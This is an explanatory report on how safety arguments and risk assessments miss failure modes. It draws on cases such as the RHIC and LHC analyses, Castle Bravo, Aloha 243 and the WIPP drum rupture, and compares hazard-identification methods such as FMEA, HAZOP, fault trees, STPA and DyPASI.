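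Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Physicists once estimated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a less than two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated.

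The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe otherwise. They corrected the flaw and calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year. The reassuring conclusion still held even though the original argument was flawed, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed.

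### Castle Bravo and its disputed explanation

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, is a well-known example of a model failure. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

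The usual explanation, given by Nuclear Weapon Archive and repeated by Ord and colleagues, concerns the lithium in the fuel. One isotope, lithium-6, produces tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, when it absorbs a neutron. On this account, the designers expected the other isotope, lithium-7, to be almost inert, but fast neutrons from the fusion reaction broke it up and made more tritium, which greatly increased the yield. If this were right, Bravo would be an ideal example of an unmodelled interaction, between lithium-7 and neutrons from the rest of the fuel.

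Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), reject the lithium-7 explanation for Bravo's yield in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that knowledge of lithium-7 was poor. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the likelihood of one tritium-producing reaction at 50 millibarns, the standard unit for this measure. By July, Los Alamos had estimated the total for such reactions at 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. But in simulations with modern Los Alamos codes, lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect another error in the original calculations, perhaps in how they represented materials under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

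Outsiders can't easily check simulations of nuclear weapons, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than a story that Bates and Chadwick call "folklore". Bravo is still an example of experts misjudging a dangerous experiment by a factor of two, but no longer a good example of harm from a neglected lithium reaction. Accident investigators can learn from the correction, because the designers had badly underestimated a reaction, but that error apparently did not cause the unexpectedly large explosion.

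### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular argument is flawed, or the risk if it is. The table shows how much the total risk depends on these two values when the claimed risk is one in a million.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 0.01% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
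| 1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 9,000, so the objection is a good reason not to treat any of them as a measurement. But leaving the possibility of a flaw out of the calculation sets its probability to zero, which is also a guess and a less plausible one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, argues that decision-makers often have to use rough expert probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice.

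Error rates in other fields can limit guesses about the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply dose errors in about 1–2% of administrations, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Neither figure measures how often safety cases are flawed, but both make it hard to believe that a complicated argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). That figure may be correct if the argument behind it is right, but it is too small to include the chance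 that the argument is wrong.

The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the figure people would have used without the argument, such as one based on the accident rate of similar systems. The LHC has no similar systems, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a disaster that could kill 6.5 billion, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They wanted the people responsible to justify believing that it was that low, though they didn't claim to know that it was higher.

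When a claimed risk is close to zero, doubt about it tends to raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Doubt could as easily lower the estimate if the claimed risk were near 50%. The formula matters even if it might be wrong. Ord and colleagues give an example in which the formula raises a claimed risk from one in a billion to one in a million, but has a 90% chance of being mistaken. The average of the two figures, weighted by those chances, is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original claim.

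### Known and unknown omissions

Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about what a probabilistic risk assessment leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides it into known and unknown omissions. The NRC treats it separately from uncertainty about the numbers in the model, such as a pump's failure rate, and from uncertainty about how to model something already included, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling.

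Analysts know about some of the omissions in a plant's risk assessment. The assessment may not cover earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. Analysts may also have left out a failure because they thought it was negligible, or because specialists had no agreed way to model it, as with ageing equipment or the effects of the plant's organisation. When such a gap matters to a decision, the operator can extend the assessment or use a bounding analysis to show that the missing part contributes little to the risk.

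NRC says bounding works only for omissions that analysts know about. It relies on other measures, such as safety margins, for unknown ones. NRC also recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which can reveal an omission while its effects are still small.

This division is sensible, but one group may know about an omission that another doesn't, as with open-air clouds of petrol vapour before Buncefield. Analysts may also wrongly think they have dealt with a gap. At Idaho, a reviewer who saw that the evaluators had screened out other forms of beryllium might have assumed that beryllium needed no further analysis.

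### Why safeguards fail together

Supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments can reduce the chance that it is flawed. Ord and colleagues praise a study of the LHC for doing this. The study argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if neither argument held, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

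Engineers multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards in the same way, and the multiplication goes wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of several pumps fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables every pump at once, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake in the maintenance manual. The chance that all of them fail is then:

**chance that all n fail = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)ⁿ**

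The first term covers shared causes and does not depend on the number of pumps.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second pump reduces the risk a good deal, but the third and fourth reduce it very little further. An analyst who multiplied the four pumps' separate failure probabilities would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100,000. A different kind of pump with its own power supply would help more than a fifth identical one.

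American reactor analysts use operating records to estimate what share of failures have a common cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure, the alpha factor, which is the share of failure events in which a given number of the components in a group fail together. For two motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the alpha factor for both failing is 0.0107, or about one failure event in 93. If each pump failed to start once in 1,000 attempts (an invented rate), both would fail about once in 47,000 attempts. Multiplying the two pumps' rates, which assumes that they fail independently, would give only once in a million.

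The proportion depends on the cause. When something in the environment stopped a pump of this kind from starting, it disabled both pumps in about 3.5% of events. Strainers are also more prone to shared failure than most equipment. This fits what happened at Barsebäck, where the same insulation fibres reached both working strainers.

An alpha factor partly makes up for an incomplete list, because it includes shared failures whether or not anyone had thought of the cause. But analysts need recorded events to estimate the factors, and these have become rarer. Ma and colleagues report that American plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The factors also can't reflect a shared cause that is possible but has not yet occurred.

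### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a record has missed. The Good–Turing estimate is named after Alan Turing, who devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen:

**chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases**

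The share of past cases whose kind appears only once in the record indicates how often a new case will be of a kind not seen before. If one case were removed from the record at random, it would surprise someone who had only the others exactly when none of them was of the same kind.

Suppose a chemical company has records of 200 incidents and sorts them by cause. Some causes recur often, such as leaking valves (45 incidents) and wrong labels (30), but 12 causes appear only once. The chance that the next incident has a cause not on the list is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. If the company has ten incidents a year, it should expect one with a new cause about every 20 months. Because 12 is a small count, the true chance could easily be 3% or 9%.

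The estimate assumes that past and future incidents come independently from the same unchanging mix, which is often untrue in safety work. Installing a new process changes the mix. Fixing each known cause removes familiar incidents but leaves the unseen ones, so a larger share of the remaining incidents will be new. Staff may also be more likely to report a strange incident than a routine leak, which would make the estimate too high.

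The estimate also depends on how analysts define a kind of incident. It will be zero if they group everything under "fire", "leak" and "explosion", because no kind will appear only once, and 100% if they describe each incident in so much detail that every one is unique. Analysts should therefore choose categories that matter for prevention, and count two incidents as the same kind if the same safeguard would have stopped both.

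Even a good estimate gives only the frequency of new kinds of event, not their severity. The 6% might all be paint spills, or it might include an explosion. If a system has never had a serious accident, analysts can count near misses instead, but they then have to assume that serious accidents arise in similar ways.

### Accidents that better analysis might not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the reasoning. Large systems always contain small faults, such as a stuck valve or a hidden warning light, and nobody could remove them all. Any one harmful combination of faults is extremely unlikely, but a system with enough interacting parts has so many possible combinations that one of them will eventually occur.

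Perrow thought this most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled one, effects spread too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex, but the collapse of one department won't immediately bring down the others. An assembly line is tightly coupled but easy to follow. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked filter interrupted the cooling water. Backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this to the operators. A relief valve then stuck, and its indicator was misleading.

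Downer accepts this account but adds "epistemic accidents", which happen because engineers held a well-founded belief that turned out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant died, and 65 other people were injured.

Boeing had divided the 737's skin into panels about 10 inches square, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches. Engineers believed that small cracks around rivets would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Boeing had pressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew short routes in salty air. Water had got between badly bonded sheets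 and corroded them, which put stress on the rivets, and a row of tiny cracks suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches.

The two kinds of accident call for different responses, as a comparison based on Downer's shows.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A chance combination of small, ordinary faults | A reasonable belief that is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
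| Likely to happen again in the same way? | No | Yes, until engineers correct the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little about the individual parts | Something new about how the technology behaves |

The difference also affects the Good–Turing estimate. If most accidents came from chance combinations, nearly every one would be the first of its kind, and the estimated chance of a new kind of accident would stay high even as the record grew. If most came from false beliefs, similar accidents would recur and investigators could gradually remove their causes.

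Analysts can easily apply the labels "epistemic accident" and "normal accident" too generously. Downer defines an epistemic accident by whether the underlying belief was reasonable, and people will disagree about that. The official Aloha investigation faulted the airline's maintenance, while Downer puts more weight on what nobody knew about fatigue. The 787 battery accident also involved a false belief, but the only test supporting it, a single nail test, was such weak evidence that the accident looks preventable. Even specialists who agree that interactions matter classify accidents differently. Bloomfield and Rushby count Chernobyl among accidents caused by unexpected interactions, but Perrow did not consider it a normal accident.

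Researchers at Berkeley developed a more hopeful approach, known as high-reliability theory. They looked for what aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that do dangerous work with few failures have in common. Downer points out that Perrow considered normal accidents a minority, although the Berkeley work is often set against his. Good organisation could prevent many accidents even if it couldn't prevent every one. A safety case needs evidence that it can make accidents as rare as the case claims, and studies of successful organisations can't provide that evidence for a new system with a short record.

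Civil aviation is the best evidence for optimism. Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability can't work in principle, yet do work in practice. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* he attributes much of aviation's success to cautious design and decades of learning from accidents. Manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, for example, because much of what they had learned about how aluminium cracks would no longer apply. An industry can't easily copy this approach if it has few units, changes its designs rapidly or faces accidents too terrible to learn from.

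Bounding analysis can offer some protection even when the list of accidents is incomplete, if the bound does not depend on how the accident happens. The invented plutonium store cannot release more than the 1,000 grams it holds, even if a can bursts for a reason nobody considered. A bound based on the worst expected fire does depend on how the accident happens, and in the tests on reactor sumps even the largest amount of debris was not always the worst case. In terms of Ord's formula, storing less material lowers the chance of serious harm when the argument is flawed, whereas checking the analysis lowers the chance of a flaw.

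Such broad bounds can be too severe to use. If fuel depot operators had to assume that all the petrol on a site would form one exploding cloud, they might find few places to build. Operators therefore usually accept a less severe bound that excludes some accidents, and they need evidence that those accidents can't happen.

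## Methods for finding failure modes nobody has listed

An operator can't show that an accident is impossible until somebody has thought of it. Engineers have many methods for identifying possible accidents, and *DyPASI Methodology* (Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) cites a review that covers more than 40. Each method gives analysts questions to ask about a starting point, which may be a part, a deviation, a harm, a decision, a pair of chemicals or an old accident. An analyst who always uses the same starting point will tend to miss the same things.

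The drum that burst at WIPP can serve as a shared example. According to *Thermochemical Reactivity Hazards of TRU Waste Constituents* (Scheele, Minette and colleagues, 2016), workers at Los Alamos mixed the free liquid and the drained nitrate salts separately with wheat litter, then packed both mixtures into the drum. The target was three volumes of litter to one of salt, but investigators put the actual ratio at roughly 0.7 to 1.

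Any judgement about what a method would have found in this drum is made in hindsight. Someone who already knows that wheat and nitrates reacted can steer almost any method towards that answer.

### Parts and deviations

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the components of a system and the ways each one can fail. A valve might stick open, stick shut or leak. For each failure they work out the effect on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the scores:

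**risk priority number = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection**

Ranking failures by the product of their severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can be misleading. A deadly failure that is rare and easy to spot might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate one scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so a team working down the list would deal with the deadly one later.

An FMEA of the drum would list "blocked" as a failure mode of the vent and rising pressure as the effect, which in hindsight is a valuable clue. The obvious failure mode for the litter is that it doesn't absorb the liquid, but the wheat litter did absorb it, so an analyst could have passed it as satisfactory. FMEA is also a "bottom up single thread analysis" (Ericson, 1999), so analysts follow one failure at a time and might never consider a blocked vent together with litter that makes gas.

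In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides the process into steps, states what the designers intended for each step and applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention to identify possible deviations. For every deviation that makes sense, the team discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The table shows the usual guide words applied to one step, whose intention is "mix three volumes of zeolite litter with one volume of drained salt".

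| Guide word | Possible deviation | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody adds litter | Will free liquid remain? |
| More | The salt is wetter than expected | Can the litter hold it all? |
| Less | The crew adds 0.7 volumes of litter | What does the unabsorbed acid do? |
| As well as | Acid remains between the salt grains | Does it react with the litter? |
| Part of | The crew mixes only the top layer | Are there pockets of pure salt? |
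| Reverse | The litter releases liquid later | Where does the liquid collect? |
| Other than | The crew uses wheat litter | Can the litter burn? |

The last row points to the mistake only if the team takes zeolite as the design intention. A team working from the later recipe, which used wheat litter, would have seen no deviation, because HAZOP teams look for departures from a design they presume is sound. They also usually consider deviations one at a time.

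### Working backwards from harm

A fault tree, like the one for the solvent fire in the invented store, starts from harm. The analyst's statement of the unwanted event has to include the conditions that make it a failure. An NRC guide gives the example of too little coolant flowing through a reactor core while the reactor is generating heat. A tree for the drum might begin like this:

```
Drum releases its contents underground
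  OR
  |-- Something outside breaks it
  |     OR
  |     |-- Roof falls on it
  |     |-- Vehicle hits it
  |-- Pressure inside breaks it
        AND
        |-- Contents make gas
        |     OR
        |     |-- Radiation breaks down plastic or water
        |     |-- Waste reacts chemically
        |-- Gas cannot escape fast enough
```

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the top event. Here a roof fall is a cut set by itself, but a chemical reaction produces the top event only if the vent cannot relieve the pressure. In hindsight, the tree has two advantages over the FMEA, in that it shows pressure from inside the drum alongside the roof fall that WIPP's analysts concentrated on, and it links the reaction to the vent's capacity.

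However, the chemical branch is in the tree only because an analyst put it there. An analyst who thought treated waste was inert would have left it out, and the finished tree would have looked just as complete. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) states that a fault tree is not exhaustive and covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. NRC's *Fault tree*, a short definition for the public, is less accurate because it describes a fault tree as identifying all the pathways to a system failure.

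### Control and interaction

Accidents can also happen when no part has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, which worked as designed, so nobody could drive the cars ashore. An FMEA of either the device or the ferry would have found nothing wrong.

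Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method, to find such cases. According to slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, FMEA is for failures that may not be dangerous, while STPA is for dangers that may involve no failure. Fault trees, HAZOP and STPA can all cover dangerous failures.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. STPA calls these states "hazards", using the word more narrowly than usual. In a chemical reactor exercise in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, Thomas gives deaths from toxic exposure as one loss and the release of a toxic chemical as the matching hazard. For the drum, the loss could be people inhaling plutonium and the hazard a release of radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning components at this stage, because an analyst who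 writes "lid failure" is less likely to think of other causes.

The second step is to diagram the control structure, showing who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. For the drum, engineers write the packing procedure, a crew follows it, and inspectors use the crew's records to accept or reject the drum.

In the third step, analysts take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe:

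- **Nobody takes the action.** The engineers don't specify a type of litter.
- **Someone takes it when it is dangerous.** The engineers specify wheat litter for waste that contains nitrates.
- **Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The engineers change the litter before a chemist has reviewed the change.
- **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** The crew stops adding neutraliser while the waste is still acidic.

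Finally, analysts write loss scenarios that explain how these things could happen. For example, an engineer might have believed that all cat litter was inert, or misread "inorganic" as "organic", and nothing in the records would have revealed the error. Analysts also consider how a correct instruction could still end in harm. The handbook's prompts include changes in the controlled process over time, which could lead an analyst to ask what happens as the waste dries.

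Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". That claim covers only the categories, so an analyst can fill in all four and still miss the dangerous case. For example, an analyst would write "for waste that contains nitrates" only if they already suspected that nitrates matter. STPA's fourth step, building scenarios, is even more open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for it, partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

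*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes that STPA can help analysts anticipate. The change of litter involved both. In hindsight, STPA would probably have led analysts to examine who approved the change and what they knew, but it would not have shown them how the mixture behaves once it has dried.

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), devised by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to study everyday work. They describe each activity by six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They ask how each activity varies in practice, link the output of one activity to the aspects of others, and look for places where ordinary variations could reinforce one another.

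In the drum example, a procedure might be slightly vague, a buyer might choose a convenient brand, a reviewer might be in a hurry and a drum might wait longer than planned. None of these is a failure, and each might be harmless alone. FRAM helps analysts see how they could combine, if the analysts know how people actually do the work and not just what the procedure requires. Its weakness is that it produces many possible combinations, because almost every activity connects to several others, and gives no probabilities to show which ones matter.

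### Chemical compatibility and calorimetry

Chemists can look for dangerous combinations by sorting the substances in a waste stream into groups, such as acids, oxidisers and organic materials, and writing the groups along both edges of a grid. Each square records what can happen when two groups mix, such as heat, fire, toxic gas or an explosion. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, WIPP's approved method derives from one published by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Board also wants evaluators to look for corrosive vapours and shock-sensitive materials.

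Anyone checking an accurate inventory of the drum against the grid would find "fire" marked where oxidisers meet organic materials. But the result is only as reliable as the inventory, and the drum that burst had passed its compatibility screenings. A grid also covers only pairs of materials, so it cannot show the chain of reactions suspected in Idaho.

A grid will also flag many harmless pairs, so chemists use calorimetry to find out which pairs react at realistic temperatures. Scheele and colleagues first heated samples of 10–50 milligrams to see whether their weight changed and whether they gave off heat. They then put 1–10 grams in a small metal sphere inside an accelerating rate calorimeter. This instrument warms the sample in steps, typically of 10°C, and waits after each step for the temperature to settle. Once it detects the sample heating itself by at least 0.01°C a minute, it keeps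 the surrounding oven at the sample's temperature, so that almost no heat escapes and the reaction can run its course.

As a rule of thumb, chemical engineers treat an operation as safe if self-heating in this instrument starts more than 50°C above the operating temperature. The margin for the coarser first test is 100°C.

A reassuring result can depend on details of the sample. In 2005 the operator of the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state was choosing a way to clean plutonium off its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which people handle it. One candidate was Aspigel, a gel containing an oxidiser. In a 3-gram sample, self-sustaining heating began at about 190°C, 145°C above the hottest weather recorded at Hanford. In a 9.5-gram sample it began near 75°C, a margin of 30°C. Scheele and colleagues think water in the smaller sample probably quenched the early reactions.

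Cotton cloths soaked in another cleaning solution and neutralised also began to react at lower temperatures as they aged, at 180°C after three days of drying and at about 110°C after nine.

Size matters even more in storage, because waste generates heat throughout its volume but loses it only at the surface. Scheele and colleagues describe calculations of how large a cube of nitrate-soaked cloth would have to be to ignite itself. The cube would have to be 75 metres across at 60°C, about 1 metre at 100°C, and 4 centimetres at 140°C. Chemists can make such calculations only for reactions they have seen in their samples. A short test in an open dish will miss a reaction that takes months to start or needs a sealed container.

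### Hidden paths and shared causes

Sneak circuit analysis searches for unintended current paths in electrical systems whose parts all work. Analysts reduce the wiring diagram to a network, find standard patterns in it, and check each against a list of questions. In one pattern, shaped like an H, current can cross between two lines in either direction. Such a path stopped the launch of an American Mercury-Redstone rocket in 1960. Two connectors separated in the wrong order, current briefly flowed through the relay that shut down the engine, and the rocket settled back onto its pad after rising a few inches.

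The same search works for air as well as wiring. An analyst who traced every route from WIPP's disposal rooms to the surface would have found the bypass around the filters and could have asked how much air its closed dampers let through. The method requires drawings that match what was built, and it doesn't identify what might travel along the paths it finds.

In a common-cause analysis, analysts take each set of safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs and look for anything the safeguards share, such as a power supply, a location, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a source of information. In an example Leveson and Thomas give from the Boeing 787, valves were supposed to help clear smoke from the aircraft if a battery failed, but the battery's failure also cut power to the system that operated them. Los Alamos used one recipe for 313 drums, so a single mistake could make all of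 them dangerous. If the laboratory and WIPP both relied on the same record of a drum's contents, an error in that record would defeat both their checks.

Zonal analysis applies the same thinking to location. Analysts divide an aircraft or building into compartments and list everything in each one, including pipes and cables that only pass through. They note what each item could give off if it failed, such as heat, fuel or sparks, and how that would affect the items around it. They must also inspect the real compartment, because drawings rarely show every bracket and leak. In WIPP's disposal room, this analysis would have shown what a hot drum could damage, but not why a drum might get hot.

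Repository designers use long lists of features, events and processes (FEPs). A feature is something present, such as a layer of clay. An event, such as an earthquake, happens at a particular time, while a process, such as corrosion, continues. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, keeps an international list that national programmes can compare with their own. Analysts go through every entry, drop those that regulations exclude or that are too improbable or too minor to matter, and build scenarios from the rest.

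To look for interactions, a team can write the main features along the diagonal of a grid and use each remaining square for one feature's effect on another. With four features (salts, litter, air and vent), the drum would have 12 such squares. Filling in either the square for the vent's effect on the salts or the one for its effect on the litter would lead the team to consider trapped gas. The shared list keeps a team from overlooking what other countries have already thought of, but if the list omits something, every country that uses it may omit it too. Screening entries one at a time is another weakness, as it was with the beryllium in Idaho.

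### Searching past accidents

After Buncefield, European researchers developed the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification (DyPASI). In *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013) define an "atypical" accident as one that ordinary hazard identification misses because it departs from what people expect, or that analysts leave out without properly assessing it. The abstract of *Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios* attributes these omissions partly to methods that ignore the events that seem least likely.

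DyPASI starts with a bow-tie diagram, which has a fault tree leading to an accident on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Analysts then do the following:

1. They search accident databases and research literature for the site, process, equipment and substance.
2. They rank what they find by relevance and severity, from "near miss" to "disaster".
3. They turn each new scenario into a chain of causes and consequences and add it to the bow-tie.
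4. They mark which safeguards worked in past accidents and which failed, and propose new ones.

For petrol tanks at an oil depot, the search found 10 records of vapour cloud explosions, 27 of leaks, ruptures and overfilling, and 30 of fires and other explosions. DyPASI ranks the vapour cloud explosions first, although they had the fewest records, because some were disasters. The list of similar events includes seven between 1962 and 1999, all before Buncefield. The same kind of search would have helped at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, where ammonium nitrate exploded in 2001 and killed 30 people. The worst accident in the factory's safety report was a fire, although the same substance had exploded at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City in 1947.

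These examples illustrate the procedure but are weak evidence that it works, because its designers already knew which accidents it had to find. Paltrinieri and colleagues describe DyPASI as mainly reactive. It is suited to "unknown knowns", dangers that are recorded somewhere but that the analysts haven't heard of. For unrecorded dangers, they suggest monitoring indicators of poor risk management, such as how often a company reviews its safety reports and how many past accidents it considers in each review. These indicators can show that people have stopped looking for new dangers, but can't identify those dangers.

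For the drum, a search for nitrates, organic material and plutonium waste could have turned up a fire in May 2003 at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado. A glovebox there contained old rags and other debris, apparently including waste from cleaning with nitric acid and an oxidising cerium salt. The glovebox caught fire when workers began to cut it open, and four firefighters' skin was contaminated. The fire prompted the tests at Hanford, which showed that cotton cloths from the same cleaning process could begin to react at room temperature even after neutralisation, while fully synthetic cloths were stable to at least 170°C. Hanford's managers chose methods that left stable waste.

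The warning was less clear at the time than it looks now. The fire's investigator could not determine the cause, but thought the cutting had most likely ignited leaded gloves degraded by nitric acid. Someone who filed the fire under "cutting work" might never have connected it with drums in storage.

### Learning from near misses

In precursor analysis, engineers estimate how close a minor event came to a serious accident. They take the failures that happened as certain and use the existing fault and event trees to calculate the chance that the rest would have followed. Suppose the heater in the invented plutonium store sticks on, but the cut-out switches it off. The cut-out fails 3% of the time, the sprinklers 10% and the filter 1%:

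**chance of a larger release = 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00003**

The event therefore had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of leading to a larger release. Engineers can use such figures to decide which near misses to examine first. But a can bulging from gas produced by its contents would score zero, because the store's trees have no branch for it. Analysts should look first at near misses that don't fit the trees, since these reveal missing branches.

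The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board points out that, under DOE's 2014 standard, analysts may not dismiss a sequence of unlikely human errors as implausible if it has ever happened at a nuclear facility other than a reactor.

### Independent challenge

People who did not write an analysis can sometimes see what is missing from it. They learn most if they make their own list of failure pathways before reading the original, because a finished list tends to shape what a reader thinks of next. The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many pathways both teams missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

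**estimated total = first team's count × second team's count ÷ number that both found**

If one team finds 30 pathways, the other finds 20 and they have 15 in common, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 35, which leaves about five that neither has found. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to find the same obvious pathways and miss the same obscure ones, so the true number missed is probably higher.

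The Safety Board's review of Los Alamos used a simpler method. It compared four analyses of similar waste and found an inconsistency that no single facility's analysts could have seen in their own documents. But outsiders need access to the facts, which even insiders may lack. For example, the operator of Area G could not look up all the information about its own stored waste and had to request it from the contractor that ran the rest of the laboratory.

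### Tests meant to provoke surprises

Most safety tests are designed to confirm that a system works under expected conditions. Engineers can instead choose conditions that might cause trouble, keep testing until something fails, and record more than they think they need. For example, someone testing waste drums might vary five conditions by using a larger quantity of drier, warmer and older waste in a sealed drum instead of a vented one.

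All the combinations would take 2⁵ = 32 tests, but six are enough to include every pair of settings. The first uses damp, cool, vented, fresh waste in a small quantity. The other five each change three conditions:

- dry, warm and sealed
- dry, warm and aged
- dry, sealed and large
- warm, aged and large
- sealed, aged and large

Running fewer tests leaves some combinations of three conditions untested. None of the six tests uses waste that is dry, sealed and aged at once, which may well describe the drum that burst. Testers who suspect a particular group of three should add a test for it. They also have to choose which conditions to vary, and nobody will vary whether a battery case is grounded, for example, unless someone suspects that it matters.

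### Comparing the methods

Combining methods helps most when they have different starting points and need different information. For the drum, a fault tree and an FMEA would draw largely on the same engineers' knowledge of drums, so combining either one with a chemist's grid would help more than combining them with each other. The table compares where each method starts and what information it needs.

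| Method | Starting point | Omission it can expose | Information needed | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each component | An overlooked way for a part to fail | Parts list and failure modes | Harm without failure; combinations |
| HAZOP | Intended operation of each step | A departure from the design | Detailed process description | A design that is itself unsafe |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | A missing combination of causes | Knowledge of how the system works | Causes the analyst thinks unrealistic |
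| STPA | Losses and control actions | Unsafe decisions, missing feedback, flawed requirements | Who controls what, and what they know | Physics and chemistry the team doesn't know |
| FRAM | Everyday activities | Ordinary variations that reinforce one another | How people really work | Too many combinations, with no ranking |
| Compatibility grid and calorimetry | Pairs of substances, then samples | A chemical reaction | Accurate inventory and realistic samples | Three-way reactions; effects of age, size and sealing |
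| Sneak circuit analysis | Network of connections | An unintended path | Drawings of the system as built | Interactions outside the network |
| Common-cause analysis | Safeguards that should be independent | A shared weakness | Power, location, maintenance and suppliers | Shared causes nobody has recorded or imagined |
| Zonal analysis | Each compartment | Danger from neighbouring equipment | Physical inspection | Effects between distant parts |
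| FEP list | Shared catalogue | An item that others have already identified | International and site-specific lists | Items screened out one at a time |
| DyPASI | Past accidents and studies | A known danger the team hadn't heard of | Searchable, well-described records | Accidents with no precedent |
| Precursor analysis | Near misses | Weak safeguards, or a missing branch | Honest reporting and a risk model | Events the model cannot score |
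| Independent challenge | A second team's own list | Assumptions the first team took for granted | Full access to the evidence | Training and beliefs both teams share |
| Tests meant to provoke surprises | Unusual conditions | An effect no one predicted | Realistic equipment and broad measurements | Conditions nobody thought to vary |

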